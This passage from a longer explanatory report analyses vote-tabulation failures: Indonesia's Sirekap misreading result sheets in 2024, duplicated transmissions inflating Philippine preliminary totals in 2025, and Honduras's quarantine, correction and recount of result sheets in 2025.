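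VOI's *KPU Has Corrected The Anomaly Data For The 2024 Presidential Election* (2024) provides the best guide to how often the software failed, with a count of 154,541 corrected sheets. Rumah Pemilu's *JagaSuara 2024 Finds Sirekap Counting Errors in 19 Thousand TPS* (2024) reports that the website had 78.8 per cent of the data, or about 649,000 polling units, when the KPU declared the result. On those figures, at least 24 per cent of the uploaded sheets needed correcting. If each sheet has nine digits and errors are independent, that implies about 97 per cent accuracy per digit. The 24 per cent is also fairly close to what Marsudi's 93 per cent would produce if it applied to each candidate's votes.

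If the software had the same error rate on the early sheets, about 85,000 of the 358,775 uploaded by 15 February were recorded wrongly, and the KPU's 2,325 flags covered fewer than 3 per cent of them. This estimate is rough because staff may already have corrected some errors.

The volunteers' totals are lower partly because they started from a website that staff were already correcting. JagaSuara's figure of 16,095 unrepaired units is more worrying because these units, about 2.5 per cent of the uploaded sheets, were still wrong after the KPU had spent weeks on corrections.

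### Why a limit on votes did not stop them

The Jakarta Post's *New vote counting platform criticized over data errors* (2024) reports that some totals on the website exceeded the number of registered voters. A polling unit had about 300 voters at most, so 839 votes for one candidate at a single unit was impossible.

Ted Hilbert, who heads the constitutional rights group YAKIN, told Anindya that the app did not automatically reject such totals. Roy Suryo, a telecommunications commentator, claimed in Okezone's *Roy Suryo Sebut KPU Sudah Keluarkan 10 Aplikasi Sirekap dengan Berbagai Versi* (2024) that the KPU had issued more than ten versions of the app and that some lacked an earlier cut-off at 300 votes. This is only his claim, made on a talk show. The KPU said the system could detect errors, but impossible figures still appeared on the website. A check does little for the public unless it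 delays publication of the figures that fail it.

A strict limit of 300 would have stopped five of the six sheets in DKPP's examples. It would have let through the sheet from Banda Masen, where the software recorded 100 too few votes for Anies and left a plausible total of 107. JagaSuara found 13,801 vote figures for candidates that were too low, as in Banda Masen, and 11,032 that were too high. An upper limit cannot catch a figure that is too low unless another figure on the same sheet is far too high.

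Comparing the candidates' votes with the number of valid votes would have exposed the Banda Masen error, provided the software had read the number of valid votes correctly. Bawaslu's own staff at the polling units also reported results through a separate app, Siwaslu, and its figures agreed with the paper in all six cases. Automatically comparing the two systems would have been a better check, because it would have flagged all six errors. Six cases are too few to show how reliable Siwaslu was nationally, but Indonesia already had the second record that such a check needs.

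### Who corrected the figures

The poll workers saw the errors first. Many had written the numbers themselves a few minutes earlier and still had the sheet in front of them. But in the presidential contest, they could only mark the software's reading as matching or not matching, according to VOI's *KPU Says 1,223 TPS Still Wrong Conversion Of Presidential Election Results* (2024). The KPU had withheld the edit button to keep the results "original". One poll worker told Anindya that the app wasn't ready in time for training, so the staff went through a document instead and didn't know what to do when the app failed.

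Operators in the regency and city offices therefore had to correct the errors by comparing the photographs with the numbers by hand. The public continued to see the old figures while they worked. The KPU also assigned 500 of its staff, in three waves. Members of the public helped by posting screenshots, and Hilbert says that many mistakes were corrected only after they had gone viral. JagaSuara likewise found that the corrected errors were mostly extreme and the remaining ones small. Correcting extreme errors first is a sensible way to limit embarrassment, but a hundred errors of 20 votes distort a total more than one error of 800 votes.

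In the legislative contests, poll workers could edit the figures. Legislative sheets list far more candidates, so there are many more chances to misread them. Yet by 27 February the KPU had corrected figures for only 13,767 polling units in the lower house contest, about one for every 11 corrected in the presidential race. The difference suggests that letting poll workers fix the numbers prevented many errors, although polling units may have uploaded fewer legislative sheets and staff may have dealt with the presidential race first.

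DKPP thought they should have had that power in every contest. The KPU had reason to worry about tampering, but the website also displayed the photograph, so anybody could have spotted a dishonest edit. Alternatively, the KPU could have withheld any figure that a poll worker marked as not matching until a second person corrected it.

Checking every presidential result sheet before publication was also feasible. At 30 seconds per sheet, the 500 staff could have compared all 823,236 photographs with their figures in about 14 hours each. This would have delayed the running total by a few days, but even without it, results from only 71 per cent of polling units had reached the website five days after the vote.

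Bawaslu had already raised the problem on 13 February, the day before the vote, when it wrote to the KPU asking about reports that the software's figures did not match the photographs and that nobody could correct them. On 17 February it advised the KPU to stop showing the figures but keep uploading the photographs. This was good advice, because the photographs allowed volunteers to find the errors. The KPU took down its charts only on 5 March, when Idham Holik told VOI (2024) that it would show only the "authentic evidence", meaning the photographed sheets.

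### Was it fraud?

Many of the viral screenshots showed extra votes for Prabowo, the eventual winner, as did five of the six examples before DKPP. Both losing candidates challenged the result in the Constitutional Court. A witness for Ganjar, Hairul Anas Suaidi, had written a program that repeatedly copied the KPU's website. According to the court's *Ganjar-Mahfud Witnesses Reveal Vote Inflation on Sirekap* (2024), he testified that a check on 1 April found 23 to 28 million suspicious votes. He said the numbers did not reconcile while the candidates' percentages hardly moved, and he suspected somebody had converted invalid votes into valid ones.

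The steady percentages prove little, because once several hundred thousand polling units from all over the country have reported, each candidate's share will barely change, with or without fraud. The website's figures will also fail to reconcile if many of them were misread. JagaSuara compared the website with the result sheets and found errors totaling less than two million votes, with overcounts and undercounts added together.

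Its breakdown also makes a plot to help Prabowo look unlikely. All three candidates had figures that were too high, and on balance the errors added 142,475 votes to Prabowo's total, 362,233 to Ganjar's and 324,536 to Anies's. (The components published for Anies actually give 414,536. Somebody may have typed 493,276 for 403,276, which would account for the whole difference.)

Random misreading can easily look like deliberate inflation. When a polling unit has about 300 voters, the correct hundreds digit is nearly always 0, 1 or 2, so most ways of misreading it make the number larger. In JagaSuara's data, overcounts of Prabowo's votes averaged 120 votes and undercounts averaged 48. Someone looking for large errors will therefore find mostly extra votes, and supporters of the losing candidates had a reason to share the errors that favoured Prabowo.

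All these comparisons assume that the result sheet is correct, so they could not reveal a sheet that officials had filled in dishonestly. The seven checks on unit 014 could not reveal swapped figures either.

The KPU's main defence was that the paper count decides the result. Marsudi said the vote count would have been the same if Sirekap had never existed. In April 2024 the Constitutional Court agreed that the official result came from the manual count at each level and rejected the claim about Sirekap, according to the court's *Court Rejects Ganjar-Mahfud's Allegation of Presidential Election Violations* (2024). It also criticised the app because its data offered no certainty and caused public uproar. The court said a competent and independent institution must audit Sirekap before its next use, and suggested that a body independent of the election organisers might run the app.

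The defence is right about who won, but it also implies that the preliminary result was of little use. In Geneva, the preliminary figures were accurate enough to expose an error in the official ones. Sirekap's figures were too inaccurate for that, so a difference between the website and the official count usually meant only that the software had misread a result sheet.

An audit would help only if it tested how accurately Sirekap reads result sheets. The court noted that two government agencies had already audited Sirekap, and the KPU defended itself before DKPP with certificates for information security. Such certificates cover matters such as protection against break-ins, but a secure app can still read 39 as 839. In a useful audit, auditors would photograph several thousand completed sheets with ordinary phones and publish the share that the software read without error.

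DKPP ruled in August 2024 that the KPU should have ensured the accuracy of what it published, and gave six KPU members a warning. It relied on a figure of 1,223 misread polling units, although the KPU had announced more than a hundred times as many corrections in February.

### Changes since the presidential election

The KPU used Sirekap again in the regional elections of 27 November 2024. The main change, according to Berita Jakarta's *Jakarta KPU Socializes SiRekap for Gubernatorial Election 2024* (2024), was that poll workers now had to make sure the photograph and the numbers matched before sending them, and could then lock the data. This moved the human check ahead of publication, as Marsudi had recommended in court. VOI's *KPU Fixs Sirekap For The Accuracy Of The 2024 Regional Head Election* (2024) reports that the KPU planned rehearsals in every regency and city in October, and describes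 an offline mode in which poll workers could send party agents a copy of the sheet by Bluetooth.

The preparations still ran late. The technical guide, KPU's *Petunjuk Teknis Sirekap Pilkada 2024* (2024), took effect on 22 November, five days before the vote. Antara's *KPU RI 34 dari 37 provinsi telah unggah form D Hasil* reported that 34 of 37 provinces had uploaded their official forms for the governors' elections by 12 December. That figure doesn't measure how accurately the software read the polling units' sheets.

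Indonesia has not yet decided Sirekap's future. In April 2026 the anti-corruption commission recommended phasing in both electronic voting and electronic collation, after finding signs that people were bribing election officials to manipulate results (*KPK Temukan Indikasi Penyuapan terkait Proses Rekrutmen Penyelenggara Pemilu*, 2026). In October a petitioner challenged the transparency of app-based counting at the Constitutional Court (Akhyar, *Transparasi Penghitungan Suara Berbasis Digital Dipersoalkan di Sidang UU Pemilu*, 2026).

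Muhammad Khozin, a member of the parliamentary committee working on a new election law, wants to improve Sirekap and postpone electronic voting until digital security is stronger. He argues in Faisol's *Anggota DPR Nilai E-rekap Lebih Mendesak Ketimbang E-Voting di RUU Pemilu* (2026) that digital counting from the polling unit upwards could shorten collation, which now takes up to a month. He also wants officials to compare the digital documents with the manual results. Parliament aims to finish the law by March 2027, two years before the next general election is due.

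## Duplicate transmissions in the Philippines, 2025

Philippine voting machines count the ballots and transmit the results themselves, so software doesn't have to read handwriting. The unofficial totals were still wrong on the night of the midterm elections of 12 May 2025, because thousands of polling units appeared twice in the files sent to the media and observers. After the Commission on Elections (Comelec) supplied corrected files, the leading Senate candidates' totals fell by almost a fifth, and people on social media suspected vote-shaving.

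### Where the machines sent each result

Voters fill in a paper ballot and feed it into a counting machine. When the polls close, the machine prints the polling unit's result sheet, called an election return, and transmits the same figures. There were 93,287 polling units, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Philippines 2025 Final Report* (2025).

According to *Comelec inspects data server facility* (Aning, 2025), the returns were meant to go to a server for the city and municipal canvassing boards, which begin the official collation, and to Comelec's central server. They were also meant to go to five separate "transparency servers" for the media, two political parties and two observer groups, NAMFREL (the National Citizens' Movement for Free Elections) and PPCRV (the Parish Pastoral Council for Responsible Voting). In GMA News' *Comelec on alleged vote discrepancy* (2025),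 Comelec's chairman, George Garcia, compared the arrangement to a group text message.

If somebody altered a return on its way to the official canvass, five other groups would hold copies that did not match it. But the EU observers noted that both parties with a server belonged to the president's alliance. The camp of Christopher "Bong" Go, the leading Senate candidate and an ally of former president Rodrigo Duterte, therefore had no server.

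Comelec's website displayed the returns but did not add them up. Comelec said no law allowed it to consolidate results outside the official canvass, according to *Data Center 3 not an 'intermediary' server* (2025). Anyone who wanted a national total that night had to rely on a preliminary one from the media or the observers.

### The night of 12 May

The polls closed at 7 p.m. Comelec soon had 34.38 per cent of the returns while PPCRV could see none, according to Manila Bulletin's *Here are the alleged irregularities in the 2025 polls, according to PPCRV* (2025). PPCRV's first files came at about 8:15 and contained headers but no votes. PPCRV spokesperson Ana de Villa Singson said in ABS-CBN News' *PPCRV explains discrepancy on elections results* (2025) that a "huge, huge file" followed a little after 9.

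Bombo Radyo (2025) reports that some files were blank or malformed and others had mismatched hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one digit in the file changes the code. The receiver recalculates the hash and compares it with the sender's. Comelec's IT staff blamed the mismatches on servers that had failed to synchronise. This is plausible, because a server that sends an updated file with the old version's hash will cause a mismatch even without tampering.

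Once the data arrived, Go's total rose quickly and then fell by more than five million:

| Time | Where the total appeared | Go's votes | Share of his official total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:47 p.m. | Media server | 25,270,001 | 93.2% |
| 12:01 a.m. | PPCRV | 26.22 million | 96.7% |
| 1:32 a.m. | Media server | 26,683,453 | 98.4% |
| 2:11 a.m. | Media server | 21,599,993 | 79.6% |
| Before 8 a.m. | PPCRV | 21.62 million | 79.7% |
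| Official result | National canvass | 27,121,073 | 100% |

The first figure comes from the Daily Tribune (2025). PPCRV's two figures come from ABS-CBN News' *PPCRV explains 'duplicates', reduced votes in partial count* (2025), and the official total comes from Baron's *Bong Go sets record for most senatorial votes* (2025).

The official total provides a test of the correction. At 10:47 p.m. the media server had 74 per cent of the returns, but Go already had 93 per cent of his eventual votes, which suggests that his total was about 5.2 million too high. The next morning PPCRV had 79.9 per cent of the returns and Go had 79.7 per cent of his eventual votes. The close match is good evidence that the correction removed duplicates rather than genuine votes.

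GMA News's figures for 1:32 and 2:11 show that all 12 leading candidates, not only Go, lost between 18.4 and 19.2 per cent of their votes. Bam Aquino, from the opposition Liberal camp, lost 18.6 per cent, and Go's party colleague Ronald dela Rosa lost 19.2. Anyone padding the vote for a favourite would probably not have given every rival the same percentage increase. Bombo Radyo puts the number of duplicated polling units at 15,001. One extra copy of each, added to about 74,500 genuine returns, would make up 17 per cent of the data, which is close to the share the candidates lost.

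The top 12 stayed the same, but Bombo Radyo says that the rankings of about 7,600 candidates changed across all contests. Some local candidates may therefore have wrongly believed that night that they had won.

### How to remove a duplicate

Suppose a newspaper receives the results from the invented ward's three polling units in two files. The first contains the results from units 014 and 015. The second should contain only those from unit 016, but it also repeats those from 014 and 015.

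| File | Unit | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 014 | 187 | 143 |
| First | 015 | 96 | 121 |
| Second | 014 | 187 | 143 |
| Second | 015 | 96 | 121 |
| Second | 016 | 130 | 118 |
| **Sum of all rows** | | **696** | **646** |
| **Sum with each unit once** | | **413** | **382** |

Every row is a correct copy of a genuine return and would pass any arithmetic check on its own. But X's total is 283 votes too high, and X's lead over Y has grown from 31 to 50. Duplicates can also change the winner. If unit 015's return alone had arrived three times, Y would have led 624 to 605.

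William Yu, PPCRV's IT co-director, explained in *PPCRV seeks 'transparency' on poll transmission duplicates* (2025) that each row had a code for the polling unit, a code for the contest, a candidate's name and a vote count. Each combination of the first three should occur only once. A program can therefore filter out duplicates simply by keeping the first row with each combination and ignoring exact repeats. If a repeat has a different vote count, the program should set both rows aside until someone has checked the printed return, because either could be wrong. It should not match rows on votes alone, since a candidate can easily get 96 votes in each of two polling units.

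A hash check would not have caught the duplicates, because it tests only whether a file arrived as the sender sent it. In the example, the second file already contained the repeated units when the sender calculated its hash, so the receiver's hash would match. Comparing the two files' hashes wouldn't reveal the repeated units either, because unit 016, which is only in the second file, makes them differ anyway. That night, the hash check flagged files that were probably just out of sync, and it could not detect the error that added five million votes.

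### Who should have cleaned the data?

On the morning of 13 May, Garcia asked who had published the inflated figures and suggested that somebody was spreading misinformation. He then blamed the receivers, who in his view had no program to filter out duplicates, according to *Comelec denies vote discrepancy in partial, unofficial count* (2025). In GMA News' *Eleksyon 2025* (2025), he said that Comelec itself was not allowed to process the data because it sent results in real time.

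He had a point about the receivers. NAMFREL said its system had detected and corrected the duplicates, according to Daily Guardian's *NAMFREL Flags Voting Machine Issues, Data Gaps in 2025 Polls* (2025), so a filter was feasible. Yu conceded that PPCRV had assumed from past elections that each row would be unique. PPCRV had reason to doubt that assumption, because in the 2013 election its own script had failed to delete earlier files as new ones arrived, and it apologised for the inflated tally, as Rappler reported at the time. In its statement on 13 May, PPCRV (2025) said it had held back its results while it checked them and that its data reflected "proper filtering of duplicate entries". But its public display at 12:01 a.m. had shown the inflated total for Go.

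Comelec's explanation of where the duplicates came from is much less convincing. Its spokesman, Rex Laudiangco, said in Daily Tribune's *Comelec* (2025) that whenever the machines sent returns, they included all the earlier ones. But a counting machine in one polling unit has no other unit's returns to include. Danilo Arao of the watchdog Kontra Daya asked how duplicates could arise if each machine sent its result once, directly to every recipient.

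Most likely, a program gathered the returns into files after they had left the machines. NAMFREL asked whether this happened on the receivers' servers or somewhere else. Two civic groups later alleged that Comelec had routed everything through an illegal server at a data centre in Makati. Comelec replied that the building housed only the five transparency servers, which received the returns directly. If the program ran on those five servers, Comelec could be right that there was no intermediary and still be responsible for the duplicates.

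The file sizes are also evidence that the fault was Comelec's. Rejie Jularbal, a lawyer for the broadcasters' association, said in Rasing (2025), *Steep decline in vote count for #Desisyon2025 likely caused by duplicated file*, that the media's data file shrank from about 300 megabytes to 200 at around 2 a.m., and the totals fell with it. The duplicates were therefore already in the data when the media received it, and Comelec removed them at the source. He thought Comelec should explain them, since the data came from there. By July the EU observers were reporting that Comelec attributed the duplicates to two software glitches in the system's time setup, for which the receivers would not be responsible. Perhaps the program selected returns by time of arrival, and a wrong clock made it select old ones again.

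Comelec therefore seems to bear most of the responsibility. Receivers should check for duplicates, but they also need to know whether each new file adds to the last one or replaces it, and only the sender can tell them. A page of instructions and one rehearsal with realistic files would probably have exposed the problem. The EU observers recommended a nationwide mock election that included transmission.

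Comelec also handled the correction badly. Yu says PPCRV heard at about 1 a.m. that a revised file was coming, but the public saw five million votes disappear before getting an explanation later that morning. A notice on the screen before the totals changed would have helped. Sixteen complainants asked the National Bureau of Investigation in July to investigate Comelec officials, partly for removing about five million votes without involving the five receiving groups, according to GMA News' *Comelec faces complaint for 'system interference' in 2025 polls*. Garcia replied that Comelec had already answered the allegations many times.

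### The mislabelled ballots

On 15 May PPCRV found another apparent error. At a voting centre in Dumaguete City, Comelec's data showed 930 registered voters, 814 people who had voted and 956 valid ballots. This looked like over-voting by 142 ballots, which in Nigeria would be grounds for cancelling the unit's result.

Comelec replied within a day. *PPCRV on Comelec's explanation of 'mislabeled' data* (2025) reports that the column headed "valid ballots" contained the number of scans, including scans of ballots that the machine had rejected and returned. A ballot fed in three times therefore added three to the total. Comelec corrected the column, and PPCRV declared the case closed. The explanation fits NAMFREL's reports of machines rejecting ballots because of dirty scanner lenses, though the machine's log would have been stronger proof than Comelec's reply.

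Comelec took until 23 May to explain a larger oddity, the 17 million "overvotes" in its Senate figures. In the Philippines, an overvote means that a voter marked too many names, which invalidates the ballot for that contest. The system recorded each such ballot as 12 overvotes, one for each choice the voter was allowed, so the 17 million overvotes came from about 1.4 million ballots. The EU observers said this was within the normal range, but the Computer Professionals Union rejected Comelec's explanation. Both disputes might have been avoided if Comelec had published a definition beside each column on election night.

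### Typing in the printed returns

PPCRV also had a separate record to check the transmissions against. In 2022, the machines printed eight copies of each return before sending anything, and PPCRV received the fourth, according to VERA Files. A hacker who altered a result in transit could not alter those copies.

Volunteers at PPCRV's command centre typed in the printed figures, and software compared them with the transmitted ones. The first 21,066 returns all matched, according to Manalo, in *PPCRV confirms election returns match, addresses transparency amid transmission concerns*. This was not a random sample. *PPCRV receives 20.91% of election returns* says that all the paper received by about 16 May came from the island of Luzon. (It puts that paper at 19,506 returns, fewer than Manalo says volunteers had typed in by 14 May, so one of the figures or dates must be wrong.)

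By July, after 38 days of work, more than 10,000 PPCRV volunteers had compared 61,482 returns, about two thirds of the total. In Limos, *PPCRV reports 99 percent match rate*, Singson said PPCRV had found five problems. Two were blank test reports that polling units had sent by mistake, and the other three were differences of one or two votes. PPCRV announced a match rate of 99.909 per cent, a figure also reported in GMA News' *PPCRV logs 99.909% match rate in Eleksyon 2025 polls* (2025), but three mismatches in 61,482 returns give 99.995 per cent. A rate of 99.909 per cent would mean about 56 mismatches, so PPCRV seems to have understated its match rate.

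This is strong evidence that nobody altered the transmitted returns on a large scale, at least in the two thirds of polling units that PPCRV checked. But the check could not have revealed the duplicates, because a return that arrives twice matches its paper copy both times. PPCRV also had to remove duplicates from its own printed returns before it could finish.

The comparison also could not show whether the machines had counted the ballots correctly. The printed and transmitted figures come from the same machine, so if it counts a smudge as a vote, both will contain the error. This was a real concern in 2025 because Comelec had lowered the minimum shading for a vote from 25 to 15 per cent of the oval, and voters used slow-drying ink on thinner paper. PressOne.PH's *Election watchdog touts historic accuracy, flags ballot issues in 2025 polls* (2025) reports that smudges led to unintended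 votes and invalidated choices. To find those errors, people had to look at the ballots themselves, as auditors did in a random sample of 762 polling units.

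## Quarantined result sheets in Honduras, 2025

Honduras's software kept suspicious figures out of the running total, which Indonesia had failed to do. After the general election of 30 November 2025, it quarantined 2,792 presidential result sheets because their figures did not add up. Reviewers then had to correct any misreadings and recount the ballots for sheets that still did not add up. Party appointees obstructed both steps. On 24 December the election council declared Nasry Asfura president by about 27,000 votes, with 347 polling units missing from the total.

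### Three planned stages

The National Electoral Council (CNE) has three members, one from each large party. In 2025 they were Ana Paola Hall of the Liberal Party, who presided, Cossette López of the National Party and Marlon Ochoa of LIBRE, the governing left-wing party. The parties also chose most of the polling staff, the computer operators and the people who would recount ballots. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Republic of Honduras 2025 Final Report* describes three stages:

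1. **Transmission.** Polling staff scan the handwritten result sheet, software reads it, and the unit's secretary corrects the reading. The computer sends the image and the figures to a central server, where an arithmetic check quarantines any sheet whose figures disagree.
2. **Verification and correction.** Council staff compare every image with its figures, including the sheets that passed the check. They correct the errors once the councillors approve, then compare the corrected sheets again.
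3. **Recount.** Boards of party nominees recount the ballots for any sheet that still fails, or where the council accepts a complaint.

Correcting a misread digit takes a minute, while a recount requires finding the ballots and assembling a board. Checking for misread digits before ordering a recount prevents ballots from being recounted only because software read a 3 as an 8.

The second stage was a political compromise. In June Hall and López had approved a design that let staff at the processing centre correct the software's readings. Ochoa objected that this could allow manipulation, according to CEPR, which sent observers to the election. He stopped attending meetings, LIBRE supporters kept technology suppliers out of the building, and the council was paralysed for four weeks. Under the deal of 4 August, staff would check every sheet, but all three councillors would have to approve any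 correction. The council issued the detailed rules on 29 November, the day before the vote.

CEPR points out that the final count in Honduras used the same database as the preliminary results. A quarantined sheet therefore stayed out of the official result too until somebody cleared it. Payes and Irías (2026) record in *Elecciones 2025* that López publicly described the preliminary results as only informative. In Indonesia, by contrast, the official count went ahead on paper whatever the website showed.

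### Sheets that arrived and disappeared

The EU observers put the accuracy of the machine reading at well below 50 per cent, and polling staff had to retype most of the numbers. If that is the accuracy for each figure, even a rate of 50 per cent would mean that the software read all five candidates' votes correctly on only 3 per cent of sheets. Software this poor probably slows the work down, because a secretary has to check every figure and replace most of them instead of just typing them all.

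The council had some warning from a rehearsal on 9 November, when the software often misread figures and only about 36 per cent of the expected sheets arrived.

The council presented its first results about four hours after the polls closed, with 34 per cent of the presidential sheets. By early morning it had 57 per cent. The next day the contractor, Grupo ASD, discovered that its servers had received another 16,708 sheets, 3,880 of them presidential, but had lacked the capacity to add them to the database. Those sheets would have brought the presidential figure to about 77 per cent, a record for Honduras.

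No check had flagged these sheets, because the arithmetic check covered only sheets that reached the database. Comparing the number of sheets received with the number tabulated would have exposed the gap within minutes. Instead, the council announced thousands of extra sheets after its results website had crashed repeatedly overnight, when LIBRE was already alleging irregularities.

About a quarter of all sheets had not been sent, mainly because the operators and polling staff had too little training. Over the following days officials retrieved them from the computers or scanned the paper originals. By 14 December the database held everything available, and the preliminary presidential result covered 85.2 per cent of polling units.

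### How many flags were misreadings?

The main figures for the presidential contest are these:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Polling units in the country | 19,167 |
| Sheets in quarantine on 14 December | 2,792 |
| Of these, correctly transcribed but inconsistent on paper | 1,081 |
| Of these, all others | 1,711 |
| Polling units with no sheet at all on 14 December | 38 |
| Recount list after corrections | 2,103 |

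The 38 missing units were not among the 2,792 whose sheets were quarantined. Excluding only the quarantined sheets would leave 85.4 per cent of polling units, while excluding both groups leaves the 85.2 per cent that the EU observers report.

It is less clear whether the recount list of 2,103 includes the 38 missing units. The observers say the council began with those 38 and the 1,081 inconsistent sheets and later "increased" the number, which suggests that it does. But Payes and Irías report that the council took 691 sheets off the original 2,792 for correction by hand, which leaves 2,101, too close to 2,103 for the 38 to have been added.

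About a quarter of the 2,792 flags disappeared once staff corrected the transcription. This is an estimate rather than a published count. The number is 689 (2,792 − 2,103) if the list excludes the missing units, and 727 if it includes them, because only 2,065 quarantined sheets would then remain.

The other three quarters came from the paper sheets themselves. About 11 per cent of all presidential sheets had figures that disagreed even when copied correctly. This fits what the EU observers saw. In six of the 45 counts they attended, or 13 per cent, the secretary struggled with the sheet and left arithmetic inconsistencies. As in Mexico, such a sheet may still give every candidate the right number of votes.

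Sheets with transcription errors also seem to have been more likely to be inconsistent on paper. Of the 1,711 sheets that were not on the first recount list, roughly 1,000 still failed after correction. If transcription errors had occurred at random, only about one in nine of these sheets should also have been inconsistent on paper. Crossings-out and cramped figures probably make a sheet harder both to add up and to read.

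Preliminary results were less complete for the contests with longer result sheets. On 14 December they covered 70 per cent of polling units for the municipal elections and 58 per cent for Congress, where voters can choose individual candidates and the sheets hold many more figures. Long columns had the same effect in the Wisconsin returns.

### Half a million votes in quarantine

Asfura finished with 1,479,822 votes and Salvador Nasralla of the Liberal Party with 1,452,796, a margin of 27,026. The average polling unit had about 195 valid votes, so the 2,792 quarantined sheets held roughly 545,000 votes, or 20 times the margin. Changing the gap between the two men by an average of ten votes per sheet in Nasralla's favor would have reversed the result.

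Holding these sheets back was reasonable. It is much milder than cancelling results, as Nigerian law requires for over-voting, because officials can reverse it. But it meant nobody could know who had won until the review was finished, and the lead had already changed twice in the first days.

The council could have made the wait easier by publishing a second total including the quarantined sheets as written, since most of them probably recorded the candidates' votes correctly. The public would have been somewhat reassured if both totals had shown the same leader, and if the leaders had differed, people would have known how much depended on the recounts.

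### Three votes for every correction

Verification started on 1 December, stopped two days later because of software errors, resumed on 9 December and finished on 13 December. Checking all the sheets, including unflagged ones, was a good idea because a person looking at the image can detect figures swapped between candidates, as in unit 014, while an arithmetic check cannot. In two polling units, EU observers saw printed slips with swapped figures after staff had already corrected them. This was caused by a programming error that affected only how the figures were displayed.

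The corrections were then delayed for more than a week. The councillors only had to agree that the database should match the paper sheets, but Ochoa would not approve the changes. According to CEPR, he told colleagues that his team needed an image of each sheet, a clear identification of the error and the proposed correction.

The request was fair. The Consejo Nacional Electoral's *Acuerdo Ejecutivo No. 74-2025* (2025), the rules for complaints, required parties that wanted a correction to supply a table comparing the sheet with the database, and the council should have been able to produce the same for its own corrections. Staff had just spent days comparing the images with the figures, so the documents should have been easy to assemble. The EU mission regarded the refusal as obstruction.

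Hall and López removed the unanimity requirement by majority vote, on 20 December according to the EU observers and 21 December according to CEPR. Staff corrected the presidential figures on 22 and 23 December. They had no time for the second verification, and a few errors remained, including those at polling units 371, 7213 and 8708.

LIBRE members told CEPR that Ochoa's absences from certain votes were a legitimate way to obtain guarantees against fraud under rules that required unanimity for some decisions. They said the party's suspicions came from the 2017 election, when the Organization of American States called for a new vote after finding deliberate intrusions into the computer system. A party with one of three votes has good reason to fear the other two parties, but the unanimity rule gave each party a veto over copying numbers from a page that all of them could see. It would have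 been enough to require unanimity for the procedure, let two reviewers from rival parties approve each correction, and send only their disagreements to the councillors. The EU mission recommended double blind entry instead.

The delay also undermined the parties' complaints. Parties had ten days after the election to request a recount, so the deadline passed on 10 December, almost two weeks before the corrected presidential figures existed. Until then they had only the original data files, which still contained many misreadings. They therefore alleged fraud over votes that the software had lost, often when they held a result sheet that proved their number was correct but that there had been no fraud.

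### How a 45-minute recount took 12 hours

Recounts were supposed to begin once the corrections were complete. On 14 December, with a constitutional deadline of 30 December approaching, the council decided to run both at once and deal with the presidential contest first.

It expected each recount to take 45 minutes, based on the March primaries. At that speed, 150 workstations could have finished all 2,103 recounts in about 11 hours. But Liberal recount staff protested outside, demanding a recount of every ballot in the country, and work didn't begin until 18 December. About 90 stations usually operated. The EU observers report that deliberate delays by staff from LIBRE and the Liberal Party stretched recounts to 12 hours. If every recount had taken that long, 90 stations working day and night would have needed almost 12 days.

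However, twelve hours per sheet cannot have been typical. According to Payes and Irías, Hall said on 20 December that nearly 100 boards had processed more than 900 sheets. Even if the boards had worked for three full days without a break, they would have averaged no more than eight hours per sheet.

Some boards were quick because they did not count the ballots. EU observers reported that staff from different parties colluded to enter zeros for all the candidates instead, which they had no authority to do. This would erase about 195 valid votes at an average polling unit. Because a sheet of zeros adds up, the replacement could have passed the kind of check that had quarantined the original. Only a comparison with the number of people who voted would catch it.

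On 21 December, Liberal and LIBRE staff on one shift refused to go in. According to the Liberals, a soldier had announced by megaphone that leaving sheets at zero was an electoral crime and that boards had to examine the ballots as well. This was correct, but it is worrying that a soldier had to say it.

The Liberals' part in the delays is hard to understand, because the recounts were Nasralla's best chance of overtaking Asfura. Perhaps the party thought an unfinished review would strengthen the case for a full recount. LIBRE's candidate, Rixi Moncada, had only 19 per cent, so an accurate count would only have confirmed her defeat.

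Seating every party on a recount board protects against cheating by one party, but does little when several parties would rather the recount not be done. The council could have set a time limit for each recount and sent replacement staff when a board exceeded it, but the parties also supplied the replacements.

### Could the uncounted units have changed the winner?

The council declared the presidential result on 24 December with results from 18,820 of the 19,167 polling units. Of the 347 missing, 333 had not been successfully recounted and 14 had no sheet. According to CEPR, about 395 sheets were pending the night before.

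At average turnout, 347 units would hold about 68,000 valid votes. To win, Nasralla would have needed to beat Asfura by an average of 78 votes in each unit, or 40 percentage points. With CEPR's figure of 395 units, he would have needed 35 points. He trailed by less than one point in the rest of the country, so the missing units would have had to be far more Liberal than the rest.

The roughly 1,770 units that boards did recount posed a larger risk than the missing units, because the boards were behaving badly. If the recounts had misstated the gap between the candidates by an average of 15 votes per unit, the error would have covered the whole margin. But rival parties sat on the boards, observers were present and the council streamed the work live.

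Two outside groups also tabulated the results, and the EU observers found the official result fully in line with both tabulations. Observadores Electorales por Honduras (2025), a coalition of civic groups, placed observers in a sample of 986 polling units from opening until the presidential results had been transmitted. The National Anticorruption Council tabulated nearly all of the results itself.

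The sample is good evidence against large-scale manipulation, but it was too small to decide who won. If the gap between Asfura and Nasralla typically varied by 20 percentage points from one polling unit to another, a random sample of 986 units would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points (1.96 × 20 / √986), which is larger than the official gap of 0.7. The near-complete tabulation is better evidence of who won because it has much less sampling error. Both exercises were independent of the election council, but they were less independent of each other because the anticorruption council had belonged to the network from which the civic coalition grew.

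Declaring a winner before finishing the recounts still looks bad. Even if each recount took 12 hours, 90 stations could have completed the last 333 in two days, and the deadline was six days away. The council's reason was that it had barely started on the other contests, which had more than 10,300 sheets to review. Given these numbers, moving staff to those contests was defensible, but the council should have published the calculation. Its declaration instead said that the recount should not "paralyze" the expression of the voters' will.

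### What the losing parties and critics said

Both losing parties alleged fraud. LIBRE asked for the election to be annulled, and Nasralla claimed that every result sheet contained inconsistencies. The EU observers concluded that the many problems had not affected the integrity of the tabulated results. CESPAD, a Honduran research centre, likewise found no classic electoral fraud in its *Informe de Observación Electoral 2025* (2026), although it thought the transmission failures had damaged transparency. It had criticised the 24 December declaration because the recounts and challenges were unfinished.

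CEPR is more cautious. It ran thousands of simulations on the presidential data and found no evidence of fraud, but said it lacked the resources and some of the data to assess how much the irregularities had affected the result. This is compatible with the EU's conclusion, because CEPR was describing the limits of its own study, and the independent tabulations address part of what it could not test.

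Ochoa, LIBRE's councillor, and the government said that the number of voters on 14,000 sheets did not match the number recorded by the biometric system, which identified voters by their fingerprints. They put the total difference at 982,142 votes. Just before the election, the other two councillors had removed a check that compared the two records.

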